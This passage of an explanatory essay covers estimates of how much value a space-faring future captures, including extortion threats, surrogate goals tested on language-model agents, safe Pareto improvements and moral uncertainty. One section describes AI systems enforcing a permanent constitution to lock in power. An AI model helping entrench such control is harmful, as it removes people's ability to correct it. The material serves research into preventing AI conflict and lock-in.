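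Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to stop producing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about these threats because an extortionist generally gets more leverage from the same resources by threatening to create a specific harm.

### What 1 per cent of the galaxies can do

After pooling, the linear groups use 9,910 of the 10,000 galaxies for the shared good. Now suppose that 100 of these galaxies, 1 per cent of the total, go to executed threats instead. Let a bad galaxy be w times as bad, on a linear group's view, as a galaxy of its own best project is good. The group's score is then

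0.3 × 0.981 − 0.01 × w = 0.294 − 0.01w

| How much a bad galaxy counts (w) | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.284 |
| 4 | 0.254 |
| 10 | 0.194 |
| 30 | −0.006 |
| 100 | −0.706 |

The threats do little damage if bad galaxies count as much as good ones, but the whole future is about as good as extinction if they count thirty times as much. In draft work on moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as goods, which would leave the score between 0.25 and 0.19.

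Bads could outweigh goods for several reasons. Some people think that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. On other views, the value of goods approaches a ceiling while bads keep adding up. Even a classical utilitarian, who counts pain and pleasure equally, could reach a similar conclusion if a given amount of matter can produce much more pain than pleasure.

The same harm also matters more in a future that contains less good. If the linear groups didn't pool and each scored only 0.099, a weight of about 10 would bring each score down to zero.

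The 1 per cent is an assumption, and there is little evidence to replace it with. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they haven't looked into threats in depth, and that people are reluctant to publish on them because learning about threats can make them more likely. The calculation also assumes that all 100 galaxies are bad on the same view. If extortionists instead aimed ten galaxies at each of the ten groups, using things that only that group hated, w would have to be about 294 to bring a group's score down to zero. But groups that can pool because they share a good will often fear the same bads too, which lets an extortionist threaten all ten at once. For example, anyone who is glad that distant civilisations are happy will probably be horrified if someone tortures them.

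### Which moral views threats would ruin

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill judge how likely trade is to produce a mostly-great future under different moral views. The table gives their verdicts and reasons. Joint aggregation subtracts bads from goods before applying the ceiling, while separate aggregation limits goods and bads individually.

| If the correct view is | With some executed threats | With threats prevented |
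|---|---|---|
| Bounded, joint, bads light | Likely, because the goods far outweigh the bads and bring the total near the ceiling | Likely |
| Bounded, joint, bads heavy | Unlikely, because the bads cancel much of the good | Likely |
| Bounded, separate, bads limited at least as far down as goods are up | Unlikely, because both reach their limits and the total is zero at most | Likely |
| Bounded, separate, bads unlimited or with a much larger limit | Unlikely, and probably worse than extinction, because bads outgrow the goods | Likely |
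| Linear, bads light | Uncertain: plausible if other groups' projects also serve this view, otherwise unlikely | The same |
| Linear, bads heavy | Unlikely, because the bads cancel much of the good | Unlikely unless other groups' projects also serve this view |

On most of the bounded views, preventing threats determines whether the future captures most of the achievable value, because satisfying these views takes few resources, which trade can easily provide. It makes much less difference on the linear views, whose supporters still have to compete with one another for galaxies.

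The verdicts in the last column are too optimistic for views that aggregate goods and bads separately. On those views, a few terrible star systems can ruin a future, and cruelty or neglect could produce them even without threats. The verdicts on bounded views also depend on the assumptions that the ceiling is low and that it applies to the difference humanity makes.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are very unsure which view is right. They conclude that preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it requires sacrifices, because most of the views are vulnerable to threats.

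### What majorities might forbid

People can also destroy value without meaning to harm anybody. Most rich countries criminalize distributing MDMA and psychedelic drugs. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe these drugs as arguably not very harmful to society, of little value to most people, and very valuable to a few. A space-faring majority might similarly ban minds that feel nothing but bliss. Suppose the ninety easily satisfied groups outlaw the best version of the shared good, and the ten linear groups have to use a substitute half as good. Each linear group's score falls from 0.30 to 0.15, while the ninety hardly notice.

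The ten could offer to pay for an exemption, but some people would refuse any price for permitting what they consider an abomination. And a majority that learned how much a minority would pay might start passing bans to sell exemptions, which is close to extortion. Majorities can also decline to fund what minorities value, as Forethought's paper on moral public goods notes.

The result of a vote depends a lot on what people use their votes to express. They may vote to show loyalty to their own side, whatever they think of the proposal. Even if they vote sincerely, a procedure for giving people what they want can produce a different result from one for combining their best guesses about what is right. For instance, most voters might want cheap digital servants but suspect that keeping them is wrong.

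### When too few people hold power

Even if powerful people treat one another fairly, there may be so few of them that none holds the best values. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* explores this with a simple model, which assumes that the right aim is to fill space with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Bodhisattvas" have this aim, "rivals" want the same distant galaxies for something incompatible, and "easygoers" are satisfied with space near Earth. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future is worth B ÷ (B + R), or nothing if there are no bodhisattvas.

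Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and another one in 10,000 is a rival. A future run by a hundred randomly chosen people is worth about 0.01 on average, because the hundred will usually include no bodhisattva. The average rises to 0.09 with a thousand people and 0.43 with ten thousand, and stays at about 0.50 with a hundred thousand or more. The true proportion of bodhisattvas is unknown, and Forethought roughly estimates it at between one in four and one in a million.

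Adding more people also makes it more likely that one of them is a "destroyer", who would ruin everything if they could, perhaps by setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads across the universe. Forethought's wild guess is that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. Even at the lowest rate, eight billion people would include about 80. Equal shares are therefore safe only if no single owner can destroy what the others have. Forethought thinks a lone destroyer would probably fail, because the others could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without making verifiable commitments.

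Weighing these and other considerations, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. It suspects the true figure is higher, partly because the models leave out fairness and the kind of people who seize power. The members of a small group that staged a coup would probably also have much more in common than strangers do, so they would represent fewer values than a random group of the same size. MacAskill adds that would-be dictators are more likely than other people to be sadists or psychopaths, and might torture their enemies for entertainment.

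A ruler surrounded by flatterers may also reason poorly, and Forethought thinks that going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred would bring most of the benefit of honest disagreement. A commenter on *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* doubted that spreading power would protect moral progress, because persuasion by AI could replace human debate anyway. The commenter also thought a sufficiently wise ruler could set up new ways of making progress. This is a fair objection to relying on debate, but sharing power would still make it more likely that somebody with good values has resources to use, even if nobody persuades anyone else.

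### Early lock-in and unchosen futures

Some early decisions could be almost impossible to reverse. MacAskill describes how a dominant government might train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and the army, and keep copies of the original to check that later versions' goals hadn't changed. Leaders might also live indefinitely, or design the next generation to approve of them. They could secure permanent power in stages. A government confident of staying in power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those to secure forty more.

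The first division of space could be just as permanent. MacAskill thinks star systems are probably easier to defend than to attack, because an invader would have to cross light years in view of the defenders, who could surround their system with dust that would destroy anything moving close to the speed of light. Each group could then keep its share permanently, which would protect minorities from conquest but would also protect an owner who filled a galaxy with misery. A rule against this, like a tax for shared goods, would probably have to be in place before anyone left. There may not be much time to agree on one, since sending small probes to every reachable galaxy might take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours.

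Evolutionary forces could also shape the future without anyone choosing the outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that this could happen even if nearly everyone held the same moral view. A group that puts everything into expansion will outgrow one that stops to build something worthwhile. If it grows 1 per cent a year faster, its size relative to the other group will increase about 21,000-fold over a thousand years. Equal starting shares don't prevent this if unclaimed space remains. Dividing up all the reachable galaxies in advance would help, but only if people could enforce the boundaries.

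### Giving extortionists something harmless to threaten

One proposed defence is to make threats less harmful when people carry them out. Caspar Oesterheld suggested the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published it the following year under the name "surrogate goals", according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a surrogate goal. Bob has an AI agent that makes business decisions for him, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping her from spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance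 of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

With surrogate goals, extortionists in the running example would leave the hundred galaxies empty instead of filling them with misery. Each linear group would then score 0.294, however heavily it weighed bads. Without surrogate goals, a linear group that gave bads a weight of 30 would score −0.006. But surrogate goals don't make extortion less profitable, so groups could still lose galaxies by giving in to threats.

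Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about the burnt money. If she doesn't, or if she thinks the advertisements would work slightly better, she will threaten to run the advertisements. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as one of two key obstacles, because usually neither side knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. One remedy is to make the agent somewhat less likely to give in to the original threat.

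Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models could respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones. Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than further training or a three-step method. In the three-step method, which uses a separate prompt for each step, the model identifies whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and then decides whether to give in. The third prompt contains only the translated version. This method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The experiments didn't test whether a real extortionist would believe that the model had the surrogate goal, which may be the harder problem.

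### Making conflict cheaper without choosing a winner

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how people bargain that leaves nobody worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a compromise. But they can agree to play a substitute game, in which they write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and bind themselves to act on the result. The table gives the payoffs to the first and second player.

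| What the players choose | Original game | Substitute game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the substitute game is half the original plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons as before to dare or swerve. Each can still expect to win, but if both dare, they lose much less.

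The players produce the −2 by holding a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real collision, and otherwise both swerve. The other three results use an extra move in which the second player concedes completely, leaving the first player with 8 and the second with 0. The second player would normally never choose this, but the first player can now make a binding payment to share the 8.

Groups dividing galaxies could similarly agree that, if talks fail, they will simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a general version, called renegotiation, in which each party bargains through a computer program. If their original strategies would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs replace that outcome with one that is better for everyone.

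The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but warns in its 2026 research agenda that early mistakes could stop them from doing so. Two AIs might each commit to demanding 60 per cent of a resource before learning that the other has done the same. Developers might also forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had killed everyone who could approve. Making conflict less harmful may also encourage people to make higher demands, much as insurance can encourage people to take more risks. Others will then agree to use safe Pareto improvements only if they are confident that doing so won't raise the demands they face.

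### Rules, rights and viatopia

Governments could also outlaw extortion, as they often do already. But current laws still allow some threats that destroy value. For example, Bob can lawfully tell Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if that distresses her. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that it would be very hard to draw an objective line between threats that should be legal and those that shouldn't. They are also not sure that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last.

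Banning the harm might be easier than banning the threat, because if nobody may create minds in agony, inspectors don't need to find out why someone did it. This would cover the threats that most people fear, but not threats against things that only a few people value, such as the honour of a particular god. Broader bans would restrict what minorities can do. For example, a rule against all suffering might outlaw the wild ecosystems that another group wants to preserve. The best arrangement is probably a short list of forbidden harms, with inspectors in every galaxy, and a strong right for owners to do anything else, even if the majority finds it strange.

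Such rules will last only if nobody becomes powerful enough to ignore them. MacAskill's suggestions for preventing this include buying military AI from several suppliers, training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and making new global institutions explicitly temporary.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill makes a broader proposal: society should aim for an intermediate state from which it can steer itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Just as a teenager who doesn't know what to do with their life can still get a good education, a society that doesn't know what is best can still make itself rich, knowledgeable and safe from catastrophe. It can also keep many futures open, help people reflect on their values, and design debates so that better arguments win. He contrasts this with planning a perfect society, which has a bad record, and with solving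 the most urgent problems one by one, which gives people no way to prioritise when many huge problems arrive together.

MacAskill describes the list as provisional and leaves the concrete design for later essays. The hardest part may be making viatopia stable enough that nobody can overturn it but flexible enough that people can correct its mistakes. In the running example, a group that sold 99 of its 100 galaxies couldn't get them back if it later changed its mind about what mattered. People could delay permanent sales until they had reflected for much longer. But everyone would have to wait, and the groups that wanted the most galaxies would have the strongest reason to stop waiting.

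## Reaching an estimate when it is unclear which values are right

After trade, and before any pooling or threats, the future in the running example scores 0.99 if an easily satisfied view is correct and 0.099 if one of the ten linear views is. Anyone unsure which kind of view is right has to combine these scores, and each score needs two weights. Credence is how likely the view is to be correct. Stakes are how much it would matter, if the view is correct, whether humanity goes extinct or reaches a best feasible future. If the linear views have a total credence of p and k times the stakes of the easily satisfied view, then

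combined score = [(1 − p) × 0.99 + p × k × 0.099] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × k]

With equal credence and equal stakes, the score is 0.5445, so the future is mostly great. If the linear views have ten times the stakes, the score falls to (0.99 + 0.99) ÷ 11 = 0.18.

| Stakes of linear views (easily satisfied view = 1) | 10% credence in linear views | 50% credence | 90% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
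| 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With equal credence, the future is no longer mostly great if the linear views have more than about 1.2 times the stakes. The calculation also assumes that if a linear view is correct, one of the ten groups holds it. If the chance of that is only 50%, the two main results fall to 0.52 and 0.135.

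A combined score can be low even when no better plan is available. Suppose you have 50 per cent credence in the easily satisfied view and 5 per cent in each of the ten linear views, with equal stakes. You could leave the ninety easily satisfied groups one galaxy each and give the other 9,910 to a single linear group. There is a 5 per cent chance that this group's view is correct, in which case the future would score 0.991, so the expected score is again just under 0.545. Favouring one linear group beats sharing only if you have reason to think its view more likely than the other linear views. Without such a reason, the missing 45 per cent is due to not knowing which view is right.

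### Views without a common unit

To show why stakes are hard to compare, Forethought's essay on the narrow target gives a credence of one third to each of three utilitarian views. The first puts no limit on value in either direction, the second limits it both above and below, and the third limits goods but not bads.

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
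|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Limits above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Limit above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Common-sense utopia has an average value of 0.533, so a guaranteed utopia is as good as a 53 per cent chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. But this result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying every number in the first row by 10,000 changes none of the choices that a person who holds that view would make, but it raises the average value of the utopia to 0.87 and that of the best feasible future to 3,334. The utopia then achieves less than a thousandth of the best feasible value.

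Philosophers call the choice of a common unit "normalisation". Some doubt that any choice is meaningful, because they think there is no fact about whether a loss on one moral theory is bigger than a loss on another.

### Four ways to choose the unit

The simplest method makes the gap between extinction and the best feasible future the same on every view. Averaging scores on the scale from 0 to 1 without adjusting for stakes amounts to using this method. Range normalisation instead equalises the gap between the worst and best feasible futures.

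Moorhouse and MacAskill reject both methods because their results depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Suppose someone at the time was deciding whether to save a million lives, and was unsure whether value has a limit. On the linear view, the discovery would have cut those lives' share of the value of the best possible future to less than a billionth of what it had been. On a view with a low limit, their share would have stayed the same. Under either method, the linear view would therefore have lost nearly all its influence over the decision, although nothing about the million lives had changed.

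Choosing a new unit for each decision is risky, even though the question here is about the whole future, where the extinction–best method always gives each view the same weight. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that methods which depend on the available options can recommend switching from A to B to C and back to A.

Variance normalisation rescales each view's values so that they are equally spread out across all the ways the future might go, and no view has higher stakes than another in general. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of a best feasible future, and otherwise equal chances of Common-sense utopia and extinction. On a linear view, all but the best of these futures are worth next to nothing, so the standard deviation is only about 0.10. On a bounded view that values the utopia at 0.8, it is about 0.40. Equalising the two multiplies the linear view's values by four relative to the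 bounded view's. With equal credence in the two views, the running example then scores 0.28.

The result depends on how likely great futures are. If the best feasible future had a 20 per cent chance, the stakes would be nearly equal and the example would score 0.53. The objection from the size of the universe also applies here, unless the assumed probabilities stay fixed when astronomers discover more galaxies.

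The last method compares views two at a time. The view with no limits and the view that limits only goods rank options the same way when only bads are involved, so it is natural to suppose that the worst future is equally bad on both. To make it so, we multiply the first row of the table by 10,000. The two views that limit goods rank good futures the same way, so their units can stay as they are. The best feasible future is now worth 10,000 on the view with no limits and 1 on each of the others. With stakes this unequal, the running example scores 0.10.

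The weakest step in the argument is the claim that two people who disagree about whether happiness adds up without limit must agree about how bad suffering is. Moorhouse and MacAskill support it by imagining that the ceiling on the value of goods is lowered until only suffering counts. They find it plausible that suffering is as bad on the resulting view as it is on ordinary utilitarianism. But the result is much the same if the views are matched on a familiar good instead. If the difference in value between extinction and Common-sense utopia were the same on every view, the linear view would have 8,000 times the stakes of the bounded ones.

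Forethought's paper against Maxipok considers similar methods and finds none on which the best outcomes are better if value has a reasonable ceiling than if it has none. If that is right, equal stakes is the most favourable assumption these methods allow, and someone with equal credence in the two kinds of view shouldn't put the estimate in the running example much above 0.54.

### A safe plan and a risky one

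Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two plans to show how much the choice of method matters. The safety-focused plan has a 90 per cent chance of Common-sense utopia, 5 per cent of a near-best future and 5 per cent of extinction. The upside-focused plan has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of a dystopia.

The table below shows the results using the numbers for the three views. It treats a near-best future as the best outcome and a dystopia as the worst, with extinction set at 0 throughout. Each method has its own unit, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

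| Method | Safety-focused plan | Upside-focused plan |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to best (range) | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

Under the extinction–best method, the upside-focused plan is far worse than extinction, because one of the three views values the worst future at −10,000 and a 10 per cent chance of that outweighs everything else. Pairwise comparison keeps this loss but also multiplies the gains on the linear view by 10,000, so the upside-focused plan is ten times better than the safe one.

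In Moorhouse and MacAskill's own calculations, these two methods produce the same conflicting rankings, while variance normalisation puts the safe plan only slightly ahead. That lead is fragile, since the risky plan comes out ahead with the simplified numbers here and equal chances for the four futures in the earlier table.

They draw only modest conclusions. When every option is better than extinction, linear views should probably have more influence than bounded ones. When some options are worse than extinction, some methods give weight to extremes in both directions and others only to the worst. In the running example, before threats are included, every option is better than extinction, so their reasoning lowers the score below 0.54.

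The comparison also affects whether a fair division is desirable. Giving everything to one promising group resembles the upside-focused plan, and someone who uses pairwise comparison might accept a considerable risk of dystopia to do so.

### The reply from larger universes

In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention an argument that would reverse this conclusion. Suppose you have two advisers, one with a linear view and one who is easily satisfied, and you don't yet know how big the universe is. It is equally likely to be small or a million times larger. At first, each adviser has a 50% chance of making all your decisions, whatever the size turns out to be.

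The linear adviser could offer to let the other adviser decide everything if the universe is small, in return for a 90 per cent chance of deciding if it is large. If controlling the small universe is worth 1 unit to the linear adviser, this deal raises the linear adviser's expected value from about 250,000 units to 450,000. The easily satisfied adviser cares equally about both cases and would see their overall chance of deciding rise from 50 to 55 per cent, so both advisers should accept the deal.

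Now you learn that only about twenty billion galaxies are within reach, a tiny fraction of what might have been possible. Under the deal, you should follow the easily satisfied adviser. The running example scores 0.99 by that adviser's values alone. This is the strongest argument for treating the linear scores as unimportant, because it starts from what someone with a linear view would want.

The main difficulty with this deal is that nobody made it. A linear adviser who already knows that the universe is small can only lose by honouring it. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, had suggested acting as if the deal were real, but conceded in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) that total utilitarians may not accept this. Even if you honour the deal, it only settles which view to act on. If the linear view is correct, the future in the example still captures only a tenth of the achievable value.

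Dai then asks whether we could affect larger universes after all. For example, our world might be a simulation running in a much richer universe, and our descendants might find a way out or persuade whoever runs it to let them out. If that is possible, the best feasible future contains far more than the reachable galaxies do. On a linear view, a civilisation that made excellent use of every reachable galaxy but never looked further could then score close to zero. Considering larger universes can therefore lower both the linear score and the weight given to it. Dai worries most that people will make a philosophical mistake along the way, and wants future AIs to be good enough at philosophy to catch it.

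### Letting the views bargain

Other philosophers try to avoid comparing stakes between views. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) propose imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A minority therefore always has some bargaining power.

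Suppose a parliament of a hundred delegates has to divide the galaxies in the running example. Fifty represent the easily satisfied view and five represent each of the ten linear views. If every delegate voted to give all the galaxies to their own view, the easily satisfied view would have an expected score of about 0.50 and each linear view 0.05. But the delegates can do better by agreeing beforehand to reserve ninety galaxies for the easily satisfied view and divide the rest among the linear ones. The scores are then 0.99 and 0.099, the same as after a fair division and trade.

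The approach also handles closely related views better than the simple rule of acting on whichever theory you find most likely. Newberry and Ord describe someone with 10 per cent credence in egoism and 90 per cent in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions. Under the simple rule, this person would act as an egoist, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9 per cent. The same problem would arise with the galaxies if you had 90 per cent credence in linear views but it was divided among ten of them.

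Other proposals divide resources directly. *The Property Rights Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, a 2022 working paper by the philosopher Harry Lloyd, explores assigning a share of what you own to each theory you find plausible and spending it according to that theory. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start with Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She should fund deworming pills for distant children according to one theory, and local soup kitchens according to another. They think she should split the money according to her credence in each theory, and note that philanthropists already give away billions of dollars in roughly this way.

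But splitting can go badly wrong. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, floodwater threatens ten giraffes in one mine shaft and twenty canaries in another. On one theory, giraffes and canaries matter equally, and on the other, a canary matters a quarter as much as a giraffe. There are only enough bricks to block one shaft. Half-blocking both would wash deadly debris into them and kill every animal, the worst result on both theories. Blocking neither would save six giraffes and twelve canaries. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore imagine a representative for each theory, and the representatives bargain over the final outcome instead of spending their shares separately.

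Galaxies are more like charities than mine shafts, since what one group builds usually doesn't stop another from building something else in a distant galaxy. The comparison with charities fails when one group wants to build something that another finds abhorrent. A representative who thought that a single galaxy of misery would ruin the future could not accept a division that left any group free to create one.

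Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that bargaining avoids both the problem of comparing stakes and the problem of fanaticism, where a very unlikely theory determines what you do because so much would be at stake if it were true. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Under an ordinary weighted average, a tiny credence in that theory could dominate your decisions. In a parliament, its few delegates would have to offer something in return for every vote they wanted.

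So even someone who didn't need to compromise with others would have reason to divide the galaxies in much the same way as a group of people who disagree. This strengthens the case for choosing a fair division, but it doesn't establish how good the result would be. The delegates can agree on a future that scores 0.99 on one view and 0.099 on another without combining the scores. Anyone who wants to know how much of the achievable value that future captures still has to compare the stakes across the two views or report the two scores separately.

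### Published estimates

Few people have estimated what share of the achievable value humanity will capture. MacAskill's estimate of that share, if humanity survives, rose from under 1 per cent to about 10 per cent, then fell to between 5 and 10 per cent. Forethought's essay on compromise attributes the change to its arguments about partial agreement and trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these arguments count against extreme pessimism, but that most of the value is still at risk.

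The overall estimate of 5 to 10 per cent also covers futures without fair division or free trade. Suppose, for illustration, that fair, pluralistic futures have a 25 per cent chance and all other futures are worth nothing. The estimate would then imply that fair futures capture 20 to 40 per cent of the achievable value. If fair futures had a 50 per cent chance, it would imply 10 to 20 per cent.

The exact figure makes a large difference to priorities. MacAskill points out that if survival is 80 per cent likely and the future is worth 10 per cent of what could be achieved, raising the 10 to just 12.5 would do as much good as removing all risk of a near-total loss of value this century. If survival is 99 per cent likely and the future is worth 1 per cent, perfecting the future is worth 9,801 times as much as guaranteeing survival. In the running example, with survival at 80 per cent, the same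 ratio is about 3 if the future is worth 0.54 and 18 if it is worth 0.18. These ratios measure only how much there is to gain, and MacAskill thinks the quality of the future is probably harder to improve than the chance of survival. He regards this as the strongest argument against his approach.

A much lower estimate came from the *Existential Choices Symposium*, a written discussion in March 2025 between MacAskill, four other invited guests and users of the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant believed in something like the moral power laws described earlier, and thought that at most a handful of people alive shared their exact values. The participant put the chance that humanity would converge on those values at about 2.4 in a million, but was a little more hopeful about partial agreement, and gave odds of 1 in 30 that well-informed hedonists would all come to want the same thing.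 If 1 in 20 of the people with power became hedonists of this kind, they would control 1/600 of the resources on average. The participant expected little from trade, even if it worked perfectly, because they wanted stars and many others would too.

The participant said these numbers were made up. The 1/600 figure also averages two very different cases, a 1 in 30 chance of controlling a twentieth of everything and a 29 in 30 chance of controlling almost nothing. MacAskill tested the view by asking whether the participant would really prefer a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a universe arranged by their own values, to one arranged by MacAskill's. The participant stood by the view. Most people would treat that answer as a reason to doubt it.

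At the other extreme, Nick Bostrom has suggested that many future civilisations would approach the best possible course over time if they started out good enough. Forethought's paper against Maxipok compares this to gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough to a planet. A society that could achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent. If so, nearly every future would achieve either most of the possible value or almost none, and a fair, pluralistic one would probably achieve most of it.

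MacAskill and Assadi doubt that the pull is so strong, since powerful people may not care what is good or may avoid finding out. If different groups own different galaxies, the future can also fall between the extremes, because its total value depends on how much the people with the best values control. Uncertainty about whether the pull exists also spreads out the probabilities, because combining an all-or-nothing forecast with a gradual one gives some probability to outcomes in between.

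These intermediate values matter for decisions. The paper imagines a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make the future 5 per cent less valuable for ever. If survival without this government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, creating it would lower the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, so it would be the worse choice.

Someone might also reach a more optimistic estimate by arguing that little matters on a cosmic scale unless there are objective moral truths, and that if there are, people will eventually find them and act on them. Humanity would then do best in the cases where the stakes are highest. MacAskill and Assadi don't know how to judge the first claim, but they reject the second. People who expect a moral argument to change their minds might bind themselves beforehand to use their galaxies as originally planned.

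MacAskill has since been working on a theory that is more favourable to pluralism than a linear view. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an April 2026 interview from 80,000 Hours, he describes a "saturation view", on which each further copy of the same kind of life adds less value than the one before. On this view, the best future would contain a wide variety of experiences instead of endless copies of the single best life, and ten groups with ten different projects could create much more value together than one group could by filling every galaxy with its favourite project. The ten groups might still fall far short of the best feasible future, because human tastes probably cover only a small part of the good lives that are possible.

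The theory also limits how much additional suffering of an existing kind matters, however many beings it affects. The interview's summary lists this as the view's main drawback. This limit also conflicts with MacAskill and Assadi's own argument that a hell ten times as large would be about ten times as bad.
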